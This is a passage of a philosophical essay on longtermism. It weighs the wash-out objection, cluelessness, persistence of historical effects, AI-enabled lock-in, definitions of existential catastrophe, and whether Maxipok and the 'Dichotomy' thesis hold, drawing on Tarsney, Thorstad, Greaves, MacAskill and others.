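The objection combines two claims that need different answers. One is that effects fade. If a country bans factory farming, a later government may lift the ban, or the country might have introduced one fifty years later anyway. Either way, the ban makes no lasting difference. The other claim is that effects last but nobody can predict whether they will be good or bad. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives the example of Rome's sacking of Carthage, which changed the course of Western civilisation. Even now, it's very hard to say whether the change was for the better. An AI system that preserved a constitution for a million years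 would show that effects can last, but not whether the constitution was worth preserving.

### A model of how effects fade

Tarsney's model compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is to fund the most cost-effective health programme that the charity evaluator GiveWell had found by 2021. This would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney uses as his unit of value. The second is to reduce the risk of human extinction.

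The far future begins 1,000 years from now in the model, and the grant slightly raises the chance that a civilisation exists then. This advantage lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, in the history where humanity died out, another civilisation might take its place. Either way, the grant no longer makes any difference. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the grant is

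EV = p ∫ [v_E + v_S · n(t)] e^(−rt) dt

with the integral running from 0 to T. Tarsney mostly chooses values that make the grant look bad.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years | 2 × 10^−14 |
| v_E | Value on Earth each year | 600,000 units (6 billion healthy years) |
| v_S | Value around each settled star each year | 30,000 units (300 million healthy years) |
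| n(t) | Number of stars settled by year t | Settlement spreads at a tenth of light speed |
| T | Time when the last stars burn out | 10^14 years |
| r | Yearly rate of cancelling events | Left open |

Tarsney bases p on a rough calculation. He thinks humanity could raise its chances of survival by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he sets p at two trillionths of a percentage point.

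The results depend enormously on r. The table shows the value of the grant as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

| Cancelling events per year | If humanity settles space | If it stays on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

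On Earth, an effect that lasts ten times as long is worth about ten times as much. In space it can be worth 10,000 times as much, because a civilisation that expands in every direction for ten times as long also reaches about 1,000 times as many stars. The grant beats the health programme if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years in the space version, or once every 83 million years in the Earth version. But the Earth threshold depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimistic estimate of p. If the grant were 5,000 times more effective and Earth produced 100 times as much value, the grant would beat the health programme even with a cancelling event every 170 years.

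Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by supposing there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity spreads through space, and only a 1-in-1,000 chance that r is then as low as one in a million. The grant is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme, because the two chances multiply to one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance of 47 million units has an expected value of 47 units.

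As Tarsney says, this result should make us a little uneasy because it relies on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Most of the grant's value could come from scenarios with a combined probability of around 10^−18. In the 2023 version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he reports that a reviewer might put the chance of the most extravagant assumptions, such as stars surrounded by computers full of happy minds, as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks that estimate is overconfident, but he can't show that the evidence rules it out.

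The model also applies to changes in values and institutions, where Tarsney is less optimistic. He suspects that r is higher for reforms than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform or make the same reform themselves. A good treaty on digital minds has a lasting effect only if it survives and the bad treaty it replaced would also have survived. AI enforcement could lower r by making the good treaty harder to repeal and the bad one harder to fix.

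### How far to trust a forecast

Tarsney assumes in his model that the grant helps. Thorstad puts more weight on the possibility that it does nothing or does harm. He claims that the far future matters most in some decisions, but in far fewer than many longtermists think.

Part of Thorstad's case is that large lasting effects may be too improbable to add much. If the long-term effect of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance of saving more than 50 lives is below one in a million. He doesn't say that a bell curve is always right, and AI is a good reason to doubt it here. If lock-in is possible, a few actions could have vastly larger effects than usual, so the extremes would matter much more.

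His argument about direction is harder to answer. If you drive down a road, you might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Before looking at any evidence, we should expect good and bad effects on the far future to balance, and weak evidence should move us only slightly from there. Thorstad illustrates this with a standard statistical formula. If a forecast puts the value of an action at s, a careful person should expect a value of

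s / (1 + N/U)

where N is the variance of the forecast's errors and U is how widely the true values of such actions vary. If the errors have 99 times the variance of the true values, a forecast of 1,000 units should raise our estimate from zero to only 10.

Even if this correction cuts an astronomical estimate of the benefit to a hundredth of its size, the result is still astronomical. And if lock-in makes the true values of actions vary more, U rises and we should trust the same forecast more. We therefore can't settle the matter with the formula until we have some idea of how bad our forecasts are over such periods, which nobody has measured.

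Thorstad also points out that we choose only among the options we have thought of. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on exactly the right days might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor choosing between half a dozen charities won't have thought of that option.

Thorstad allows that tracking asteroids may be an exception. Extinction can last, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and we only need to judge whether humanity's survival would be good. Since the 1990s, the Space Guard Survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Thorstad supposes that such an asteroid has a 1-in-6,000 chance of hitting Earth in a century, and that an undetected one would then have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 10^13 future lives at stake, the lowest estimate he cites, the survey would cost about $42,000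 for each expected life saved. (Thorstad gives $7, which seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance.) The best health charities can save a life for less, but some estimates of the number of future lives are vastly higher, and the survey's cost per life falls in proportion.

AI is much less predictable than asteroids. Thorstad gives the example of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer. In late 2023 they lost their influence on its board, and their money may have helped to build a company that makes dangerous systems. Someone trying to improve the rules for digital minds or space could just as easily make them worse.

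### When we can't put a number on it

A single best estimate may be the wrong way to describe such deep uncertainty. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, driving to the shops might delay another driver, change which child that driver later conceives, and so change the rest of history. We have no more reason to expect better effects than worse ones, so Greaves argues that we can treat the two as equally likely and ignore them when deciding what to do. In complex cases, we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, could affect population, economic growth and how well governments provide services. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

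One response is to estimate the expected value of each option anyway and choose the highest. Lewis (2023) explains in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves accepts this may turn out to be right, while Mogensen thinks it naive because no precise probability can reasonably sum up what we know. Both explore using a set of probabilities instead. Suppose a treaty would make the future 2% better according to one reasonable member of the set and 1% worse according to another. If we have no grounds for preferring either, the treaty's expected value doesn't tell us whether to sign it.

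In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that we set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They conclude that this favours helping people in the near term. The main objection is that their method can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. They argue that a natural extension of the method stops anyone from exploiting this.

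Cluelessness is a more serious problem than fading for anyone who hopes to use AI to make good changes permanent, because better enforcement does nothing to solve it. But it affects some cases more than others. Under almost any reasonable set of probabilities, permanent rule by a sadist ranks below permanent democracy. It's much harder to say whether the United States or China would govern better over the next million years, or whether giving each digital mind one vote would turn out well.

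### What has lasted so far

Economists have tested whether events from centuries ago still affect people today. In Thorstad's reading, they have mostly failed to find lasting effects. For example, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared heavily bombed districts of Vietnam with other districts decades after the war. The heaviest bombing fell near the wartime border, so they used each district's distance from it to help separate the effects of bombing from those of earlier poverty. They found no lasting difference in poverty, consumption or population. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

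Some attitudes seem to have lasted much longer. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied more than 300 German towns that had Jewish communities in the Middle Ages. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many of these towns blamed their Jewish neighbours for the plague and murdered them. Nearly 600 years later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in those towns as in the others, and the Nazi Party won more votes there in 1928. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders helps to weaken such attitudes.

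Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so it tended to move men into the fields and women into the home. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn studied records of how more than 1,200 ethnic groups traditionally farmed. They found that the descendants of plough users have less equal views about gender today, and that fewer of the women have paid work. The pattern also appears among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose ancestors farmed differently.

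Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) casts doubt on much of this research. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so maps of historical causes and modern outcomes tend to have large patches of high and low values. Such patches often line up by chance, and a test that treats every town or country as a separate piece of evidence would then find a strong link where none exists. Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause with randomly generated patches. In many of the studies, these explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical cause did.

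Defenders of these studies can reply that the best ones don't rely on a single map. Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns with others nearby, and studies of immigrants' children compare people living in the same country, though neighbouring ancestral homelands may still resemble each other. Statisticians can also correct for resemblance between neighbours. Kelly's criticism is a good reason to distrust a simple correlation between a medieval map and a modern one, but it doesn't show that early effects never last. Thorstad adds that findings of lasting effects are rare and that most of the events behind them did comparable good or harm at the time. The African slave trade, for example, may still reduce trust in the regions it hit hardest, but it also killed or enslaved millions of people.

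### From centuries to a million years

Even the most convincing of these results covers only a tiny part of the relevant time. For an institution to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing each year must be only about 0.00007%, or 1 in 1.4 million. This table shows why we can't tell from a few centuries of history whether anything is that stable.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 600 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
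| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 55% | almost zero |
| 0.01% | 94% | almost zero |
| 0.00007% | 99.96% | 50% |

If a belief has lasted for 600 years, that is roughly what we'd expect whether it will almost certainly be gone in 100,000 years or has an even chance of lasting a million.

In judging whether early effects will last, the chance that the rate of change will drop may also matter far more than its past average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that institutions keep failing at 0.1% a year forever, and a 10% chance that technology soon cuts the rate to almost zero. An institution then has an almost 10% chance of lasting a million years, and practically all of that chance comes from the second possibility. Tarsney makes the general point that when we don't know the rate, the lowest rates we take seriously dominate our expectations about the distant future.

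History is more useful for judging whether an early effect would last until lock-in. A norm with a 2% chance of disappearing each year has about a 55% chance of surviving until lock-in if that is 30 years away, but about a 0.2% chance if it is 300 years away. If AGI makes lock-in possible within decades, several centuries of persistence, as in the German towns, would be more than enough. But AI could also speed up social change before then. If those 30 years brought as much change as 100 ordinary years, the norm's chance of surviving them would fall to about 13%.

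### Why change might stop

MacAskill's main reply to the objection is that constant change in the past doesn't mean change will continue. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. AI could end the constant change by removing its main causes, such as ageing, rebellion and foreign rivals. MacAskill expects that some people would use this opportunity, since rulers have often tried to crush competing beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, for example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

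This reply works well against the claim that effects always fade. Bombed cities provide little evidence about a world with no ageing, no rival powers and no new inventions. But the roulette wheel is a slightly awkward comparison for someone who wants to influence the result. The ball settles permanently, and the croupier's throw affects where it lands, yet nobody at the table can use that to choose a winning number.

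MacAskill also estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, as the average squared distance from the expected value. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The expected value is 50 and the variance is 2,500. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the outcome, and otherwise we learn nothing, the expected variance falls by a third. It falls by the same amount if events are certain to move the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other. So the estimate could describe a modest chance of complete lock-in or a near-certainty of partial lock-in.

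*Persistent Path-Dependence* doesn't derive the figure of "about a third". It cites Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. MacAskill also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive technological and industrial growth, and fairly likely that somebody would then try to keep control. Suppose lock-in needs AGI this century, someone who attempts lock-in, and an attempt that works. With a 90% chance of AGI and 60% for each of the other two steps, the chance of lock-in is about 32%. If those two steps are 20% likely each, it's under 4%. Nobody has evidence that would rule out either pair of numbers, so the figure is best treated as one well-informed person's judgement.

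*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and a co-author, gives a looser estimate that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Both could still be quite unlikely.

A fall in variance also doesn't show that anyone can steer the outcome. If the great powers tossed a coin to decide who would govern for ever, most of the uncertainty about the future could disappear, but nobody could have improved the odds. MacAskill argues that some choices have predictable effects, but the estimate measures how much will be settled this century, not how well we can influence it, so the objection about direction remains largely unanswered.

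### Whether extinction is special

Many people who accept the wash-out objection make an exception for preventing human extinction, which seems to guarantee a lasting difference because extinction is permanent. MacAskill thinks this is less clear than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours.

If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If that never happened, he gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, our region would stay empty in only 25% of cases. In the other 75%, another civilisation would live here if we died out, so our survival would affect only who lives here.

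If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it would be if nothing replaced us. In the worked example, where the future is worth 100 million units, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth 250,000 units instead of a million. If the replacements would be more than a third better than us, extinction would increase the expected value of the future. So a case for preventing extinction based on the far future needs at least a rough judgement of how good human civilisation would be compared with the alternatives.

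These probabilities are very uncertain. Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume that replacement civilisations, from Earth or elsewhere, appear no more than once every million years. But he cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. The 50% chance for aliens therefore mostly reflects ignorance. If we are alone and intelligence rarely evolves twice, extinction is close to a permanent end of civilisation.

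Survival may not last either. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, avoiding a catastrophe now gains humanity about five more centuries on average. Thorstad therefore argues that if the risks are high, another catastrophe will probably soon undo our success, and if they are low, there is less for us to prevent. The usual reply is that risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing, perhaps once humanity has spread through space. Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative, since settling other planets protects us much better from asteroids than from hostile AI. The reply also assumes that the future will be far more stable than the past, and anyone who accepts that has less reason to insist that institutions will always keep changing.

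### What scepticism implies about AI takeover

A sceptic might still say that we can influence whether there is a civilisation but not how good it will be. On that view, preventing an AI takeover would have little or no long-run value, because a takeover would probably change who ran the future without leaving it empty. Suppose a sceptic expects any civilisation to be worth 100 on average, whoever runs it. Cutting the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points then adds nothing to the expected value of the far future. If an AI-run civilisation would be worth only 20, the same cut adds 8, but a sceptic who believes this must accept that we can predict and change the quality of the far future.

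*Beyond Existential Risk* therefore argues that full scepticism doesn't support Maxipok, only the narrower aim of making sure that some civilisation descended from ours survives, even if AI runs it. Someone with that aim would have no long-term reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority in his book *The Precipice*.

A sceptic could reply that if AI systems feel nothing, a galaxy full of them could be as worthless as an empty one, and a takeover would be much like extinction. This is reasonable, but it depends on an unresolved question about consciousness, and it fails if AI systems can be happy or suffer.

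A more moderate sceptic could more easily argue that we can compare an AI-run future with a human-run one, but not two human-run futures with each other. That depends on how large and how predictable the differences are, so the sceptic would have to defend the claim separately for a global dictatorship, a treaty on digital minds and a division of the galaxy.

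## Whether trajectory change adds anything to existential risk

We may not need a separate idea of trajectory change, even if people can make a human-run future lastingly better or worse. A bad enough permanent treaty would be an existential catastrophe, so preventing it already counts as reducing existential risk. Trajectory change adds something only if some lasting differences in value are too small to count as existential catastrophes but big enough to affect what we should do. Whether such differences exist depends partly on what the future could be like and partly on how much value must be lost for us to call it an existential catastrophe.

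### How much has to be lost

Apart from extinction, Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes only "permanent and drastic" losses of potential, and Ord's, in *The Precipice*, includes only the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither specifies how much potential must be lost. Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, though he said that very little of our potential can remain after an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis, a research group, would make the threshold explicit by requiring the loss of "the vast majority" of our potential, and calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes".

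Ord's definition still covers many futures that look peaceful. His examples include a world that never recognises some important kind of injustice, which could describe the treaty that treats digital minds as property. Keeping civilisation as it is now would also qualify if we could have done far better. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, who may be perfectly happy at the time. The word "catastrophe" can sound odd here because, as a contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, a future could achieve a tiny fraction of what was possible and still be vastly better than the world today.

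Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, objects that "potential" is hard to pin down. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. If our potential is the best future that remains possible, it hasn't fallen at all, because that 1% chance keeps the best future possible. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. If E is the expected value now, E_C is what it would be if the event happened, and E_X is what it would be if humanity died out immediately and painlessly, the loss is large enough when

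E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

This definition can give different results from one based on the best achievable future. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the expected value of the future is 10. (Forethought's *Better Futures* describes a similar view, that even if we survive, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.) The table shows what happens if some event permanently fixes the future's value.

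| Event | Share of the best future lost | Change in expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 100% | −100% |
| Value fixed at 1 | 99% | −90% |
| Value fixed at 8 | 92% | −20% |
| Value fixed at 40 | 60% | +300% |

A world stuck at 8 is an existential catastrophe compared with what we could have had, but not compared with what we expected. A world stuck at 40 has lost most of its potential, but reaching it would still be very good news. Greaves would class its arrival as an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that at least roughly doubles expected value.

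On Greaves's definition, the same piece of work can both reduce existential risk and improve the future. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to include or omit an amendment procedure, and the future is worth 18 with the procedure and 2 without it. The expected value is then 10. Omitting the procedure would destroy 80% of that value, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of 50%. A diplomat who gets the procedure included has made an existential catastrophe less likely, even if they were only trying to write a better treaty.

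Greaves also separates causing a loss from revealing one. If a regime has secretly made itself permanent, the public's expectations will collapse when they find out, but the catastrophe happened earlier. The definition therefore counts only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal about the past. It also depends on extinction being very bad. Someone who thinks humanity's early extinction would be an improvement, perhaps because of how we treat animals, would need a different benchmark.

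### Beckstead's challenge and Bostrom's reply

In 2013, Beckstead and Bostrom discussed whether existential risk was the right focus. Beckstead objected that the enormous potential value of the future isn't enough reason to put existential risk first. Preventing extinction is obviously better than improving social norms so that the future goes one millionth better. But improving the norms might be much easier, or far fewer people might be working on it. Beckstead therefore proposed focusing on trajectory changes in general.

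Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, since getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state is one. He added that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, but that it becomes useless once it amounts only to doing whatever is best. He accepted that existential risk would be a less useful concept if plausible futures were spread evenly between very good and very bad. But he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible path, in which case moderate early differences would disappear.

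Bostrom also allowed that some things, such as how well people cooperate or what they value, might affect the long-run outcome by degrees. So he and Beckstead disagreed less about the logic than about what advanced civilisations are likely to become. Beckstead replied that Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first depends on high confidence that good civilisations end up in nearly the same place.

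### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi make the disagreement more precise in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which you waste the time or money. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a future with a catastrophe is worth nothing, then

overall impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

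The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

For the world government that prevents bioterrorism, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. If we set Kb at 1, the 5% loss makes Kx 0.95. The overall impact is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

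Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, only the +0.01 counts, so the government is the better choice. That would be correct if the risk of extinction without the government were above 5%. The example therefore matters most to people who think the particular risk is small and the side effects of removing it are large.

When an action changes both P and K by a lot, the split between survival and trajectory is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an action raises P, our chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 50% to 100% and doubles K, the value of a surviving future, from 0.1 to 0.2. The formula assigns 0.05 of the total impact of 0.15 to survival and 0.10 to trajectory. But we could just as reasonably value the extra survival at the higher K, which would swap the two figures. The total is the same either way, so it's a better guide to action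 than either part.

Maxipok was meant as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample can't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi therefore argue against a stricter version. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

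A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this claim is much stronger than what many supporters of Maxipok believed. A rule of thumb can be useful without being true in every important case, and the test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow another rule. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests other things to work on, but it doesn't make that comparison.

### Whether good societies end up alike

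Maxipok would be good advice if Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures are almost all either near-worthless or near some very high value, and that nothing we do can move them anywhere else. If that were so, the world government's 5% loss would be impossible, or at least temporary. MacAskill and Assadi also assume that we can change the odds of ending up in one group rather than the other, and that differences within each group are small. They reject three defences of Dichotomy, though they don't think the matter is obvious.

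One defence is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best path. Perhaps moral progress works like a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If so, any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%, while worse societies would drift towards zero.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care. Even if moral knowledge motivated everyone who had it, a dictator who liked their existing aims could avoid acquiring it. Competition might also push societies in one direction, but not necessarily a good one, and people who understood the pressure could coordinate to resist it.

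A better argument for convergence starts from wealth. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more. Suppose that spending x on yourself and y on moral causes gives you a satisfaction of

100 ln(x) + y

You would spend only the first 100 units on yourself, because after that you would value each extra unit more as a donation. You would give away half of 200 units and 99.99% of a million. If AI makes people rich enough, even those with weak moral motives might devote almost everything to doing good.

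MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops needing more once they are, but if a thousand people want this, they can go on outspending each other forever. People who spend nearly everything on moral causes may also be wrong about morality, and could, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their favourite god.

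Another forum commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is right, even if they don't yet know what that is, should come to agree more as they share evidence and arguments. This wouldn't work for one person who simply wants to help chickens and another who simply wants to help cows, since evidence wouldn't change what either wants. People who did come to agree could also still be wrong. The argument therefore depends on how many powerful people would be willing to discover that their moral views are mistaken, and on whether they could still change course by then.

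### Whether there is a ceiling on value

A future might also be nearly as good as possible without anyone aiming for it very precisely. A hundred billion people might live wonderful, free lives on a healthy Earth or elsewhere, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. Few of us would trade that future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that value has an upper limit, and that a merely excellent civilisation could get close to it. A limit would also stop tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating every decision.

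The limit would have to fall in a fairly narrow range to support Dichotomy. If it were too high, many surviving civilisations would fall well short of it. If it were so low that the world had nearly reached it already, there would be little reason to care so much about the far future.

A limit on total value would also make our choices depend on what exists elsewhere in the universe. If there are already many happy alien civilisations, the universe may be so near the limit that nothing we do adds much. Our contribution would then be tiny compared with the total, so the value it added would be almost proportional to its size. Someone who believed in the limit would therefore act much like someone who didn't, except that they would care more about preventing losses than about making gains.

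The biggest difficulty is suffering. A civilisation ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be, bad futures could range from slightly to almost unimaginably bad, and improving them could matter more than anything else. Humanity's survival could even have negative expected value. There are around 10^22 star systems within reach, so if one excellent solar system were nearly as good as any future could be, even a tiny chance of filling the rest with suffering could outweigh all the good we might do. Maxipok would then be badly wrong, since following it means trying to avoid extinction.

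A forum commenter doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who could end their lives would do so. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. Digital minds may be another exception, because the law might not give them the right to delete themselves, and an owner could stop them from doing so.

### Whether the best is far better than everything else

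Dichotomy might be true even without convergence or a ceiling if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most intense happiness per unit of energy. A civilisation that filled space with something else could be pleasant and still achieve less than a thousandth of the possible value.

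This is less certain than it can sound. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that is weak evidence about which arrangements people are likely to make. People make working cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our senses respond less and less to each addition of light or sound, and pleasure may work similarly. Pleasure could have diminishing returns and still vary greatly in intensity, because holding twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn but many times better than eating ice cream.

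You can test your intuitions by choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience physically possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably take the guaranteed ten years or at least hesitate, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better. But we may be bad at imagining how good an experience could be. There was little evolutionary pressure for joy to be as intense as pain, since an animal can lose everything in a minute but can't gain anything comparable so quickly. A designed mind might not have that limit on its joy.

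*Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic on this defence, which seems right. One reader's example shows why the defence is hard to dismiss. If our descendants mistakenly insisted on staying biological, they might need a thousand times as many resources to support each happy life. On a view that adds up happiness, that mistake would lose 99.9% of the possible value. Many people would find it absurd to call a galaxy of happy biological people almost worthless, and how absurd it seems depends largely on how much value they think extra people add.

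### Shared resources and uncertain theories

Even if only valorium matters, its producers may get only part of the universe. If they control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible future. Raising their share to 31% before space is divided makes the future about 3.3% better without preventing anything like an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi consider this one of the two strongest general arguments against Dichotomy. Individuals might similarly divide their own resources between themselves and moral ends.

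But dividing space among enough groups could make possible futures more alike. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of using its equal share well. With four groups, the proportion of space used well typically varies by about 23 percentage points around an average of 30%. With 10,000 groups, it varies by only about half a point. A forum commenter argued that the main task would then be to survive until the division, because the average would be hard to change.

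This is a problem for the argument from divided resources, but it doesn't show that Dichotomy is true. Futures that cluster tightly today could still move together if something affected all the groups. For example, if better public debate before the division raised every group's chance from 30% to 40%, the whole future would become about a third better. This doesn't establish that anyone could cause such a change.

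The other general argument is that nobody should be confident in any of these theories. If one theory puts all the probability at 0 and 100 and another spreads it evenly, a mixture of the two gives some probability to everything in between. This is correct, but how much it matters depends on the weight each theory gets. Suppose there is a chance q that Dichotomy is false and the world government would permanently lose 5% of the future's value, and that otherwise later progress would repair the damage. Accepting the government has an expected value of 1 − 0.05q, while refusing it is still worth 0.99, so refusing is better only if q is above 20%. Someone who is 90% confident in Dichotomy should therefore still accept the government, even though their overall forecast isn't dichotomous.

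That calculation assumes equal stakes on both views. A supporter of Dichotomy could say that the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy were true, so it deserves extra weight. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if a theory deserves extra weight because it makes the best use of resources 1,000 times better than the rest, a theory that makes it 100,000 times better deserves even more, and one that makes it ten billion times better deserves more still. Unless we consider a theory a hundred times less likely each time its stakes rise a hundredfold, the theories with the most extreme stakes will end up determining our decisions.

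### Narrow targets, trade and threats

If very good futures are hard to reach, survival alone won't be enough to reach one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that, without a serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. This claim is weaker than the one about valorium. If most surviving civilisations achieved between 5% and 40% of what was possible, none of those would capture most of the achievable value, but the best could still be worth eight times as much as the worst.

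Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that a mostly great future is very unlikely just because few possible futures would be that good. It draws a comparison with aircraft, which are common because engineers wanted to fly, even though hardly any ways of shaping metal produce one. Most people could come to agree on what is good and act on it. If they don't, a minority who care about it might still get much of what they want by bargaining.

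Trade could work well because people want different things. Suppose one group wants Earth and the nearby stars to stay wild, and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. If each took half of every region, both would be disappointed. If they traded, both could get nearly everything they wanted without agreeing about ethics. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that digital minds get 99.99% of resources relies on the same idea.

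Moorhouse and MacAskill think that partial agreement combined with trade is a more plausible route to a great future than near-universal agreement, but threats could ruin it. A group that wanted more resources might threaten to create suffering minds unless others handed some over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trade raised the future's value from 30% of the best possible to 80%. If 5% of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did ten times as much harm as a unit put to its best use did good, the harm would cancel the gain. Even threats that nobody carried out could make the future worse, because people would give up resources to prevent them. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest alone would produce a great future, because such a future is too specific a target to hit by accident.

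Bargaining also makes it less likely that futures fall into two groups. A slightly better agreement could make the future slightly better, while threats could make its value negative by any amount. An agreement not to make threats could therefore be very valuable even if nobody expected a catastrophe without it.

### Whether most lasting harms are existential anyway

The critic who objected to the stricter version of Maxipok also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could be locked in and would predictably harm the long run would make the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, most lasting harms are existential catastrophes. The critic accepts exceptions, such as a galaxy divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But if exceptions are uncommon, Maxipok could still be a good guide to most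 decisions.

This version is much harder to refute than the original. Permanent rule by someone with poor aims could easily destroy more than 90% of the future's value. A treaty that let owners mistreat digital minds could do the same if nearly everyone alive were a digital mind. The world government's 5% loss is an exception, but nobody has a list of likely lock-ins and how much value each would lose.

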